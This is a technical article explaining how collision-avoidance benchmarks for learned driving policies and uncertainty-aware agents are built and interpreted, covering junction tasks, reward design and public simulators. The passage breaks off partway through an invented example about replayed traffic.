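# Collision-avoidance benchmarks for learned driving policies and the evaluation of uncertainty-aware agents

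## What is being tested: a learned driver, a crash and a measure of doubt

A learned driving policy maps what a vehicle observes to what it does next. The policy is usually a neural network trained on many simulated drives or on recordings of human drivers. To test how well it avoids collisions, researchers let it control one vehicle in simulated traffic, called the ego vehicle, and count crashes, delays and unfinished drives. Some driving agents also estimate their uncertainty about the next move, and slow down or hand over to a simpler controller when the estimate is high. Tests of these agents also check whether the uncertainty estimate rises at the right moments.

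### One drive across a junction

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a program to drive a simulated truck across a junction where obstructions hide part of the crossing traffic. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The truck is 12 metres long, starts 200 metres south of the junction and must give way.

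Once a second, the program receives the state, which consists of the position, speed and heading of the truck and of every car within 200 metres that is visible from the truck. It then chooses one of three actions. "Stop" brings the truck to a halt at the stop line, "cruise" holds its speed, and "go" takes it towards 15 m/s. The reward is 10 for crossing the junction and −10 for a collision. Coming very close to another vehicle also gives a reward of −10, but does not end the drive. The reward for all other seconds is 0. Each drive, called an episode, ends when the truck crosses the junction, when it crashes or after 100 seconds.

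The program's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.95 in this experiment, so the agent gains by earning points sooner, even though no reward depends explicitly on time. A reward of 10 points is worth 3.6 now if it arrives in 20 seconds and 1.3 if it arrives in 40 seconds.

A policy needs some way to compare actions before their consequences arrive. The value function Q(s, a) supplies it: the average return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and keeps to its policy afterwards. A neural network can learn Q from a consistency condition. The value of the present step should equal the reward just received plus γ times the best value available at the next step, so training adjusts the network to shrink the gap

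r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where s′ is the next state and a′ runs over the actions possible there. After three million training steps, the basic policy is simply to take the action with the highest Q.

Suppose, as an invented example, that "go" gets the truck across in 4 seconds nine times in ten and ends in a crash the tenth time. Its value is 0.95⁴ × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10), or about 6.5. Suppose also that "stop" leads to a safe crossing after 12 seconds, which is worth 0.95¹² × 10, or about 5.4. The policy chooses "go", and would keep choosing it until the chance of a crash reached about 17%. A policy can therefore crash often in a test even if it has learned exactly the behavior that its rewards favor.

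*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats driving as a partially observed decision process, in which the policy receives an observation, such as a camera image, that never shows the full state of the world. The paper also contrasts training a driver to pursue long-run reward with the other common method, imitation, which minimises the difference between the policy's output and what an expert did.

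### Why the policy has to drive

In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it meets next. If the truck brakes late, the policy must then cope with being closer to the crossing car. In an open-loop test, the policy plans a path from a moment in a recorded drive, and the tester scores the plan without driving it, often by its distance from the path the human driver took. Open-loop tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they cannot measure how errors accumulate, how other road users respond or whether the policy can recover. Crashes often happen at the end of a sequence of errors and responses like this.

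*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) shows why the difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests matters for collisions. It compared planners in nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A small network that received only the centre line of its route and its own recent motion scored 86 out of 100 in the open-loop test, the best of all the planners compared, even though it had no information about other road users. In the closed-loop test, where it had to drive among simulated cars that responded to it, it scored 54. An old rule-based formula for following the car ahead scored 38 in open loop and 77 in closed loop.

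Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop results better than distance from the recorded path does. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for methods that also had a score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Distance from the recorded path showed no significant correlation with the closed-loop score across seven methods. NAVSIM's total score had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods, while its collision component alone had one of 0.45. The sample is small, and all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision component, so they barely differ on it. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, so the 0.45 does not measure how well the component predicts crashes.

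One reason for the remaining gap, according to *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), is that NAVSIM tests only states at or near those the human driver reached. In the study, driving models attempted 269 turns in three photorealistic closed-loop simulators. Four models whose plans succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turn samples passed only 9–68% of the turns when they controlled the car, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the passing rule was more lenient. A heading error of only four degrees at the entry to the junction, towards each model's weaker side, made three models fail between a sixth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

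Leaving the road was the most common way to fail a turn, accounting for 38–48% of failed turns depending on the simulator. Only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. But this kind of drift also affects driving in traffic. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that when SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, drove on Bench2Drive, its own driving led to much shorter times to collision than its training data contained. Time to collision is roughly the number of seconds before two vehicles meet if neither changes course.

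Dauner and colleagues distinguish non-reactive closed-loop tests, in which other vehicles replay their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, from reactive ones, in which they adjust to it. The junction test used by Hoel and colleagues is closer to the non-reactive kind, because the crossing cars respond to one another but ignore the ego truck. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that results also depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller that turns plans into steering and braking. A collision rate therefore describes how a policy performs with a particular simulator and controller.

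### Chance in the traffic and gaps in the training

An agent at a junction can be uncertain for two reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the traffic and which more training data does not remove. For example, if a building at the corner blocks the truck's view, the agent cannot tell whether a car is about to come out from behind it. A million more drives past the building would improve the agent's estimate of how often a car comes, but it still could not tell whether one is coming now.

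Now suppose the view is clear and a car approaches at 23 m/s, although no car in training drove faster than 15 m/s. The truck detects the car, but its Q values may be unreliable because the network that estimates them was never trained on a similar state. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, and training with faster cars would reduce it.

A single probability cannot distinguish these conditions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show this with a coin. Someone who knows that the coin is fair puts the chance of heads at one half. So does someone who knows nothing about the coin and considers every possible bias equally likely, but only this second person can learn about the coin's bias from a hundred tosses. An agent that puts the chance of a crash at 10% might be in either position,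 and the remedies differ. At the blind corner, the 10% may be sound and the agent must decide how much time to give up for safety, whereas with the speeding car the estimate itself is doubtful.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman, however, treat aleatoric uncertainty as "irreducible" only for a fixed set of inputs. If the truck received a radio signal from the hidden car, the car's presence around the blind corner would no longer be a matter of chance. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) states that more data of the same kind does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring additional features can. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling choice, not a property of the world. Hoel and colleagues make such a choice in the junction experiment. A driver approaching from the side knows whether he will turn or go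 straight on, but they count his intention as aleatoric because the truck's inputs do not include indicator lights.

The distinction is harder to apply to pedestrians. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) observe that even with unlimited data, a pedestrian's next move would sometimes be ambiguous, because her path does not fully reveal her decision. They also observe that a policy trained only among cooperative pedestrians may fail when it meets an uncooperative one, and they want epistemic uncertainty to rise in that case. Both problems could arise with the same person, such as someone on an electric scooter whose intention is hidden and who moves like nobody in the training data.

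I think the natural answer is that the uncertainty comes in layers.

Some riders like this one will cut across the vehicle's path, and nothing the agent observes shows whether this rider will. This uncertainty comes from chance. The agent also does not know what share of such riders cut across, and this uncertainty comes from ignorance. Ten thousand recorded encounters would establish the share, but the individual rider would remain as unpredictable as before. The two kinds of uncertainty differ in whether more data would reduce them, and both can be present in the same situation.

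This also means that a low aleatoric estimate is unreliable where epistemic uncertainty is high, because the network bases that estimate on other kinds of pedestrians until its training data includes those encounters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman go further and argue that assessing uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible, where the world may change abruptly.

Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, considers a case in which only two models remain plausible and each gives a different answer with certainty. For example, one might predict with certainty that the rider will cut across, and the other that he will not. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still plausible. *Rethinking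 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the split contradictory and proposes a replacement. The driving experiments of Hoel and colleagues and Lütjens and colleagues both rely on disagreement, so "epistemic" has that narrower meaning in their results. The two terms are still useful to testers because aleatoric uncertainty calls for tests at blind corners and epistemic uncertainty calls for tests in unfamiliar traffic.

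### Policy, estimator and decision rule

An uncertainty-aware agent has three parts. The driving policy proposes an action. The uncertainty estimator attaches a number to the proposal, for instance the extent to which several separately trained networks disagree about its value. The decision rule then turns that number into a change of action, or lets the proposal stand. Hoel and colleagues use a threshold:

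- if the uncertainty is below the threshold, take the action with the highest Q;
- otherwise, follow the backup policy.

Their backup policy, a predefined cautious behaviour, selects "stop" if the truck can still halt before the junction, and otherwise follows the agent's choice. A decision rule can also work without a threshold. Lütjens and colleagues add the uncertainty to the cost of each candidate movement, so the vehicle keeps its distance from an unfamiliar pedestrian before an emergency arises.

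In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) made early use of a neural network's uncertainty in this way, on a small drone and a model car. Higher uncertainty raised the expected penalty for a high-speed collision, so the robot slowed down without a separate backup controller.

The central difficulty in evaluating such agents is that a benchmark score measures all three parts together. If the collision rate falls from 4% to 1% after a team adds an estimator and a threshold, the estimator may have picked out the dangerous moments, or the threshold may be so low that the truck stops at almost every junction. In the second case, a random alarm might have done nearly as well. An estimator that returned a high number in every state would prevent collisions by holding the truck at the stop line until time ran out, but it would give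 no information about danger. A good estimator can also look bad because of the policy it triggers. Hoel and colleagues point out that a backup policy that always braked could leave the truck standing in the middle of the junction and cause more collisions.

Changing one part while keeping the other two fixed helps isolate its effect, but not completely in a closed-loop test. Each intervention changes the next state, so two agents with the same policy but different estimators soon end up in different traffic, and their estimates no longer refer to the same moments. Running both estimators on the same recorded states makes the estimates comparable, but this is an open-loop test again and cannot show whether a warning would have prevented the crash.

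## How a collision-avoidance task is built

A policy's collision rate depends partly on the traffic it is tested in. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) ran the same trained agent through a simulated junction in three levels of traffic, with 1,000 episodes at each level. It crashed in 5.2% of episodes in light traffic, 17.2% in moderate and 32.2% in heavy. The rate can also change with the road layout, what the agent can observe, how other drivers behave, the available actions, the time step, the reward and the rule for ending an episode.

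### The truck's junction in detail

Hoel and colleagues built their junction in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Cars enter at random from the east and west ends of the crossing road and either drive straight on or turn right. Every car has a preferred speed between 10 and 15 m/s, and a standard car-following formula keeps it behind the car ahead. An average of 0.1 cars enter per second in the sparse version of the task and 0.5 in the dense version, where the objects that block the truck's view also stand further from the junction.

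The truck's own actions use the same car-following formula, with acceleration limited to 1 m/s² and braking to 3 m/s². The "stop" action places an imaginary vehicle just before the junction, so the truck halts behind it. Once the truck has passed the stop line, the action makes it brake as hard as possible.

These limits determine how early the agent must decide whether to stop. From 15 m/s, the truck needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. If a hidden car comes into view when the truck is closer to the junction than that, the truck can no longer stop before it.

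The truck is also slow to pull away from the stop line. Suppose it must cover 7 metres of road plus its own length of 12 metres before it is clear. At 1 m/s² this takes √(2 × 19), or about 6.2 seconds, and a car at 15 m/s travels 92 metres in that time. A passenger car 4.5 metres long with the same acceleration would be clear in 4.8 seconds. Using a long vehicle therefore adds more than a second of exposure to each crossing from a standstill.

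Hoel and colleagues chose the parameters so that no policy could do well by always behaving the same way. The best policy must sometimes drive through at high speed and sometimes wait for a long time, and it must account for both hidden cars and the intentions of visible drivers. If waiting were always right, the test could not distinguish a skilful policy from an overly cautious one.

The near-miss penalty applies when the truck comes within 2.5 metres of another vehicle lengthwise or 1 metre sideways. The drive then continues, so the truck can still earn its points for crossing.

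### Three tasks from 2026

Rahmani and colleagues used highway-env, a simulator with simplified vehicle dynamics. Their ego vehicle turns left at a junction without traffic lights. A learned policy sets the vehicle's target speed, and a conventional controller steers and brakes, using optimisation to repeatedly plan the next 16 steps.

*A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (Xie and Liu, 2026) simplifies the junction much further. Four other vehicles drive straight ahead at constant speed, with nothing hidden and nothing random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead adds complexity by using CARLA, a simulator with full vehicle dynamics, for highway driving, merging from a ramp and exiting by one.

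| | Hoel and colleagues | Xie and Liu | Rahmani and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Junction with a blocked view, straight across | Junction with an open view, straight across | Junction, left turn | Highway and ramps |
| Other vehicles | 0.1 or 0.5 entering per second | 4 | 2, 5 or 10 at the start, then more | 8 to 44, depending on traffic level |
| The policy's choices | Stop, cruise, go | Nine accelerations from −4 to 4 m/s² | A target speed | Faster, hold, slower, change lane |
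| Time step | 1 s | 0.25 s | 0.1 s | 0.125 s |
| Time limit | 100 s | 20 s | 13 s | 40 s |

### Layout, density and view

Xie and Liu isolate the effect of layout by keeping the number of other vehicles at four and increasing the number whose paths cross the ego vehicle's path from one to four. They trained each policy on all four layouts together and tested it on each separately. Policies trained with a deep Q-network (DQN), the basic way of learning Q values with a neural network, crashed in 0%, 0.16%, 0.36% and 1.06% of episodes as the number of crossing paths rose. The other three training methods also had their highest collision rates with four crossing paths.

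Changing the road layout can also change which agent crashes less often. At the junction, Rahmani and colleagues' combined agent crashed less often than the same controller without a learned policy (32.2% against 36.4% in heavy traffic). They then tested both on a highway merge without retraining. Neither crashed in light or moderate traffic, but in heavy traffic the combined agent crashed in 16.7% of episodes and the plain controller in 12.2%. Rahmani and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way the policy had learned to choose speeds at the junction.

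Traffic density affects how many dangers a given policy meets and, if the agent trains in that traffic, how much caution improves its return. For a fixed agent, more traffic usually means more crashes. But in the truck's task, standard DQN agents, each trained in the traffic it was tested in, crashed in 10.7% of sparse-traffic episodes and only 4.0% of dense-traffic ones. Hoel and colleagues explain that when crossing cars are rare, driving through at full speed earns the highest average return, even though it ends in a crash about one time in ten. The blocked areas also differ between the two versions, so density is not the only cause.

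If cars arrived independently, the chance that none entered during the 6.2 seconds the truck needs would be e^(−0.1 × 6.2), or 54%, in the sparse version and e^(−0.5 × 6.2), or under 5%, in the dense version. A truck in dense traffic therefore spends most of its time looking for a rare gap or for a car that is about to turn off.

The effect of visibility depends on speed. Suppose a car and the truck both approach the crossing point at 15 m/s and would arrive together. The truck needs 37.5 metres to stop, so it must be able to see the car when both are that far from the crossing point. At 7 m/s the truck can stop in about 8 metres, so it can wait to brake until the car, still travelling at 15 m/s, is about 17 metres from the crossing point. Moving a building back by a few metres could therefore remove a fast policy's crashes and leave a slow policy's results unchanged.

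In the 2026 highway task, Yan and colleagues give their agent the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles from the simulator, so it does not have to estimate them from camera or radar data. Their collision rates therefore do not include crashes that sensor failures would cause.

### Why the cars ignore the truck

In SUMO, crossing cars normally brake for the truck even if it fails to give way. Hoel and colleagues switched this braking off because the additional collisions make the differences between policies clearer.

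Policies are easier to compare when the other cars ignore the truck, because more of the truck's mistakes end in crashes. Suppose policy A pulls out in front of a car in 4% of episodes and policy B in 2%, and attentive drivers would avoid nine out of ten of the resulting crashes. In 1,000 episodes with cars that ignore the truck, A would crash about 40 times and B about 20. With attentive drivers, A would crash about 4 times and B about 2, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

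Another advantage of this setting is that every agent faces the same crossing traffic. Hoel and colleagues used the same 1,000 test episodes for every agent, and the cars do not respond to the truck. Agents may reach the junction at different moments, but none can make the task easier by forcing cars to brake.

A test in which the other cars ignore the truck measures how well the agent avoids crashes by itself. Its collision rate doesn't predict the rate on a real road, where drivers slow down, swerve or sound the horn. Dividing by a constant wouldn't correct for this, because an approaching driver has several seconds to respond to a truck that creeps into view but almost none if it shoots out from behind a building. If policy A's errors were mostly slow and visible and policy B's were fast and hidden, real drivers would prevent far more of A's collisions, so A might have the higher collision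 rate in the test but the lower one on the road.

Rahmani and colleagues similarly used other vehicles that do not avoid collisions and that start in positions that create frequent conflicts. The paper attributes the high collision rates to this deliberately hostile design. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) describes an earlier junction test with two kinds of driver. A quarter of the other cars stopped at the junction, and the rest drove on regardless of what the ego vehicle did. The agent could not observe a driver's intention and had to infer it from the car's movement.

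A task can also include vehicles that actively create danger. Yan and colleagues give each surrounding vehicle an aggressive, normal or cautious driving style, which sets its following distance and how far it departs from the speed limit. In their hostile version, a vehicle in the next lane may force its way across when the ego vehicle comes near, with a probability of one in nine for aggressive drivers and one in 27 for cautious ones. Each vehicle does this at most once per episode. In multi-lane traffic, the method's collision rate was 0% without these manoeuvres and 13.4% with them, while its average speed fell only from 7.34 to 6.69 m/s.

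### Actions, time steps and what counts as contact

The actions available to an agent limit which crashes it can avoid. The truck cannot swerve and can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so it needs almost 17 metres to stop from 10 m/s. In the 2020 junction task, a car could brake at up to 5 m/s² in ordinary driving, which would stop it from the same speed in 10 metres.

In that earlier test, when every available action was too uncertain, the agent switched to a backup action that could brake at up to 10 m/s², twice the ordinary limit. An agent with the uncertainty check could therefore brake harder than one without it, and this, rather than the uncertainty estimate, may explain why it avoided some crashes. A fair comparison would give both agents the same physical limits. The later truck experiment avoids the problem because its backup policy uses the ordinary "stop" action.

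Rahmani and colleagues combine their learned policy with a hand-written rule. If the predicted time to collision drops below a threshold, the controller overrides the target speed and stops the vehicle. The combined agent's collision rate therefore reflects both the rule and what the policy learned.

The time step acts like a reaction time. If the agent makes one decision per second, a truck moving at 15 m/s can travel up to 15 metres between a car appearing and the agent's next chance to choose "stop". This increases the distance it needs to stop from 37.5 to as much as 52.5 metres. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, the extra distance would be at most 1.5 metres. An agent with the same preferences would therefore crash less often if it made decisions more frequently.

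A simulator can also miss crashes that happen between time steps. Xie and Liu model each vehicle as a point and record a collision when two points are less than 0.5 metres apart. If the ego vehicle and a crossing vehicle both move at 5 m/s, their relative position changes by 1.77 metres in each 0.25-second step, but the collision zone is only 1 metre across. If the simulator checks distances only at the end of each step, it would miss the collision for about 43% of pairs on course to meet exactly.

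The size of the collision zone matters even more. Two ordinary cars, 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, that cross at right angles touch when their centres are 3.15 metres apart. In Xie and Liu's test, vehicles are points, and passing at 1 metre counts as safe. This does not undermine their comparison of training methods, because every method was tested under the same definition and the reward discourages close passes. But their overall collision rates of 0.01% to 0.40% are not comparable with rates from a simulator whose vehicles have length and width.

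### The price of a crash

A reward changes the collision rate through training. The learning method stays the same, but it produces a different policy. The invented example in the previous section compared a risky crossing in 4 seconds with a safe one in 12. With a crash penalty of 10 points, "go" was the better choice until the chance of a crash reached about 17%. With a penalty of 100 points, the limit is the value of p at which

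0.95⁴ × (10(1 − p) − 100p) = 0.95¹² × 10

which gives a p of about 3%. The larger penalty makes the policy accept far less risk. Hoel and colleagues considered this route to caution and warn that rewards of very different sizes create numerical problems that can disrupt training.

The 2026 tasks differ considerably in how they penalize crashes. Yan and colleagues' ramp tasks subtract 320 points for a collision. An episode has at most 320 steps and a step normally earns no more than one point, so the penalty cancels everything a perfect drive could earn. Rahmani and colleagues subtract 50 points for a crash and add 20 for arriving. Their agent also earns up to 2 points per step for staying alive, keeping to the middle of the lane and driving at full speed. At ten steps a second, the crash penalty equals 2.5 seconds of driving at the maximum reward, and the agent also loses whatever it would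 have earned in the rest of the episode.

The reward in Xie and Liu has no separate crash penalty. At each step, the agent loses up to 6 points for driving below the desired speed of 5 m/s, with the full 6 lost when the vehicle stands still. It also loses 100 / (d² + 0.01) points for each other vehicle, where d is the distance in metres. The penalty for one vehicle about 4 metres away equals the penalty for standing still. Because every reward is negative, a badly chosen formula could make an early crash attractive as a way to stop losing points. This formula avoids that problem because the agent loses at least 385 points on contact, but only about 330 after discounting for standing still for the full 20 seconds, leaving the distance terms aside.

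Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, tested the effect of reward design. Several model-sized vehicles, all under learned control, cross a four-way junction, and only the safety term of the reward differs between the methods. One version penalises short distances to other vehicles. Another penalises a short time to collision, calculated as if every vehicle kept its present speed. The third uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value stays at or above zero as long as the vehicles are in a safe state. This version penalises the vehicles' chosen actions by how much they jointly violate the condition for staying in a safe state.

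Each trained policy then drove for 60 seconds, gaining a point for every vehicle that reached its exit and losing a point for every collision and a small amount for rough driving. The barrier version averaged 7.2 over all the settings tried, the time-to-collision version −2.3 and the distance version −2.8. Their best single settings scored 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5 respectively, so most of the barrier version's lead over the time-to-collision version disappears when both have good settings. The barrier version's scores also varied less between settings (a standard deviation of 1.1 points, against 3.7), so a developer with little time for tuning would have more reason to prefer it.

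These scores are a poor measure of safety alone. Leaving comfort aside, a policy could score 8 with 9 exits and 1 collision or 30 exits and 22 collisions.

### What ends an episode

In Xu and Alrifaee's task, a vehicle that crashes returns to a random entrance and drives on, so it can crash several times in a minute. In the other tasks, a crash ends the episode, so each drive has at most one crash. Readers can convert between crashes per minute and crashes per episode only if the tester also reports how long the drives lasted.

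A policy's collision rate also depends on which outcome ends the episode first, so a policy can have a low rate and still fail at the task. When Rahmani and colleagues moved a third agent, trained to steer and brake without the controller, from the junction to the highway merge, its collision rate was 0% at every traffic level because it left the road within the first few steps of every episode. Yan and colleagues' off-ramp task included a comparison method in which a rule-based driver takes over from the policy in dangerous moments. This method avoided collisions in 97.8% of episodes but took the exit in only 0.1%.

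The time limit has a similar effect. If a hesitant truck would have tried to cross after 110 seconds and crashed, a 100-second limit makes the run a timeout instead of a collision. A longer limit gives cautious agents more chances to finish and to crash. Rahmani and colleagues' 13-second limit leaves little time for waiting.

A time limit can also distort training. The truck's agent cannot observe how much time has passed. If the end of a timed-out drive entered the training data as a normal ending, the network would learn that waiting sometimes brings no further reward, and it would lower the value of "stop" for a reason unrelated to traffic. Hoel and colleagues therefore leave the last step of each timed-out drive out of the data, so that the agent behaves as if it could wait forever.

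### Which crashes the agent could have avoided

Rahmani and colleagues state that some of the crashes in their test are difficult or impossible to avoid, but do not give the share, which makes the crash rates hard to interpret. In heavy traffic, the learned policy crashed in 32.2% of episodes and the plain controller in 36.4%, so the learned policy reduced crashes by about 12%. If crashes were unavoidable in 20% of episodes, the avoidable crash rates would be 12.2% and 16.4%, a reduction of about 26%. The ranking would stay the same, but the size of the improvement depends on the share of crashes that were unavoidable.

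Xie and Liu checked whether their task was solvable. For each of their 4,500 starting states, an optimiser searched for a good sequence of accelerations. It used differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, with 8,000 candidates over 500 generations. The optimiser found a collision-free drive from every starting state, so better accelerations would have prevented all 126 crashes that the four learning methods had in 80,000 test drives.

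The search took about six minutes for a single starting state, while a trained policy makes a decision in a fraction of a millisecond, so the search is useful for evaluating policies but too slow for driving. A safe drive found by the search proves that the starting state was solvable, but a failed search does not prove the state unsolvable, because the optimiser may have missed a solution. The proof also treats vehicles as points that must stay half a metre apart, ignoring their length and width.

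The check works well here because the future is fully known. At the truck's junction, an optimiser with the same knowledge would avoid cars that the truck could not see. This would show that a safe drive existed, but not that an agent with only the truck's view could find it. Avoiding the crossing traffic is trivial on its own, since the truck can wait at the stop line until time runs out. A useful check would test whether a policy with only the truck's view can cross within the time limit without crashing.

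Hoel and colleagues' results come close to such a check. With its strictest uncertainty threshold, one of their agents had a collision rate of 0.0% in the dense-traffic test, but its average crossing took 61 seconds, compared with 33 seconds without the threshold. Nearly all the crashes of the less cautious agents were therefore avoidable, even with the truck's limited view.

#### Who was at fault

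Testers can also leave out crashes that the ego vehicle did not cause. One simple rule is to ignore a crash if the ego vehicle was stationary and another car hit it from behind. This is reasonable in a test that replays recorded traffic, because the simulator itself can cause such crashes. The recorded cars do not react to the ego vehicle, so if it stops where the human driver did not, the car behind will drive into it.

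A rule that excuses every stationary vehicle can also excuse one that was at fault. Suppose the truck pulls out, brakes in the middle of the junction and is standing still when a crossing car hits it. The rule would remove this crash from the count, even though the truck had a duty to give way. The rule has to depend on why the vehicle was there and who had priority.

How a benchmark assigns fault matters especially for uncertainty-aware agents, because an agent that brakes hard at every false alarm will be hit from behind more often in real traffic. If the tester excuses all such crashes, the results leave out the main safety harm of false alarms, and an agent that brakes constantly looks safer than it is. Publishing the total collision rate beside the at-fault rate would let readers see how many crashes were excused.

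#### What a careful person would have done

Comparing the agent with human drivers gives a standard less strict than a search with perfect foresight, which no driver could match, but stricter than a fault rule, which may excuse crashes that a careful driver would have prevented. Yan and colleagues had ten people drive the same tasks in a simulator with a moving seat and a virtual-reality display. The participants' safety varied with traffic density. The sample was small, and participants had to judge distances by eye, while the agent received exact positions.

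A computer model of a human driver can repeat the comparison in thousands of episodes. According to IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026), researchers at Delft University of Technology and the driverless-car company Waymo published such a model in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Earlier models usually described only one part of the response, such as the reaction time or the steering. The new one covers the whole response, from recognising that a situation has become dangerous to predicting how the traffic will develop and choosing how to brake, steer or do both, within human limits.

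The researchers compared the model with people in three situations: a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming vehicle enters the lane, and a car fails to give way. The model received the same information as the human drivers. Arkady Zgonnikov of Delft told IO+ that its braking reaction times were realistic and that it chose between braking and steering much as people did. IO+ gives no error figures, so this is evidence only of a general resemblance. Waymo already uses the model to compare its vehicles with human drivers. Because the company helped build the model, tests by outside groups would make that comparison more convincing.

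Any such comparison also depends on when the model takes over. Suppose a hidden car comes into view when the truck is 45 metres from the crossing point and moving at 15 m/s, and the model driver needs one second to respond. She travels 15 metres before braking and needs another 37.5 metres to stop, so the crash counts as unavoidable. If she had driven the whole approach, she might have slowed to 7 m/s before the blind corner, and could then have stopped within about 15 metres. A test that starts the model only when danger appears therefore doesn't penalise the agent for arriving too fast. In the three situations the researchers tested, somebody else creates the danger and the driver responds to it, whereas much of the skill at the truck's junction lies in choosing a safe speed before any danger appears.

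## The public driving benchmarks and what each one tests

Each junction and highway task described so far comes from a single research team, so collision rates on these tasks cannot be used to rank policies from different teams. A public benchmark gives every team the same roads, traffic and scoring rules, though benchmarks differ in which crashes they can reveal.

### From simple simulators to reconstructed streets

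Reinforcement learning needs millions of practice steps, so highway-env and MetaDrive use little computation per step. Both usually give the policy numbers instead of images. Highway-env gives it the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles on simple roads such as a merge or a roundabout. MetaDrive randomly assembles new road layouts from standard pieces, so a team can train on one set of maps and test on another. Crashes in these simulators show when a policy misjudges gaps and speeds, but not when it would fail to detect an object.

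CARLA uses a game engine to simulate camera images and lidar readings, which are distances measured with laser pulses. Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive both run on it. Their routes are short and usually contain one scripted hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out, which makes it easier to tell what caused a failure.

nuPlan and Waymax start each drive from a recording of real traffic. In nuPlan, as *CarPlanner* (2025) describes it, a drive lasts 15 seconds. The policy plans a new path ten times a second, and a standard controller steers the vehicle along it. The policy receives a map and the positions of other road users, so errors in detecting them cannot cause a crash.

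In NAVSIM, the policy plans four seconds of driving from real camera images, and the simulator executes the plan without replanning. Version 2 adds a test that uses artificial images rendered at nearby positions. It also adds reactive background traffic, according to the challenge page of OpenDriveLab, the Hong Kong research group that helps run the benchmark. Because the plan covers only four seconds, one that leads to a crash after six seconds can still pass.

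HUGSIM and AlpaSim use neural reconstruction to test driving policies. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the street from a recorded drive, then renders what the cameras would see from wherever the policy has driven. The policy therefore receives realistic images and has to deal with the consequences of its own errors.

| Benchmark | What the policy receives | Do other road users react? | Where the scenarios come from | Collisions it can reveal |
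|---|---|---|---|---|
| highway-env | Usually positions and speeds | Yes, by simple formulas | Random traffic on simple roads | Misjudged gaps when merging, crossing or changing lane |
| MetaDrive | Usually distance readings and route | Yes, by simple formulas | Randomly assembled roads | The same, on unfamiliar layouts |
| Bench2Drive | Cameras, optionally lidar | Yes | Scripted hazards in CARLA | Missed or mishandled hazards of familiar kinds |
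| Fail2Drive | Cameras, optionally lidar | Yes | Altered CARLA hazards | Missed or mishandled hazards of unfamiliar kinds |
| nuPlan | Map and object positions | Either replay or a car-following formula | Recorded drives in four cities | Conflicts in ordinary traffic within 15 seconds |
| Waymax | Map and object positions | Either replay or simulated drivers | Waymo's recorded drives | Conflicts in ordinary traffic within seconds |
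| NAVSIM | Cameras, optionally lidar | Version 1 no, version 2 yes | Selected moments from recorded drives | Crashes within a four-second plan |
| HUGSIM | Rendered camera images | Inserted vehicles follow scripts, and some steer at the ego vehicle | Reconstructed streets, mostly with added vehicles | Late reactions to aggressive drivers, contact with roadside objects |
| AlpaSim challenge, main track | Rendered camera images and a route | No, they replay the recording | Reconstructed drives from nine countries | Running into vehicles that keep to their recorded paths |

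HUGSIM scores depend mostly on the vehicles the benchmark adds to its scenarios. *LaWanle* (Gao et al.) reports that 81% of the scenarios have inserted vehicles, and that in a quarter of all scenarios one of these vehicles steers to hit the ego vehicle. A replay of the recorded human drive scores 0.88 out of 1 without the inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them, because the recording cannot react. A policy that scores 0.4 on HUGSIM has therefore beaten a recording of a human who never faced the inserted vehicles, which is a much weaker achievement than driving better than a human.

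Models with the same total score can also differ in skill. In the same study, WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA completes 68% of its turns and garage completes 51%.

### How replayed traffic causes a false crash

A replayed car can run into an ego vehicle that stops where the human did not, as the previous section explained, and a late start can have the same effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the human was waiting at a stop line with another car 6 metres behind. The tested policy waits three seconds longer, perhaps because it is unsure about a car on the crossing road. Counting from the moment the human pulled away:

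1. At 0 seconds, the ego vehicle stays where it is.
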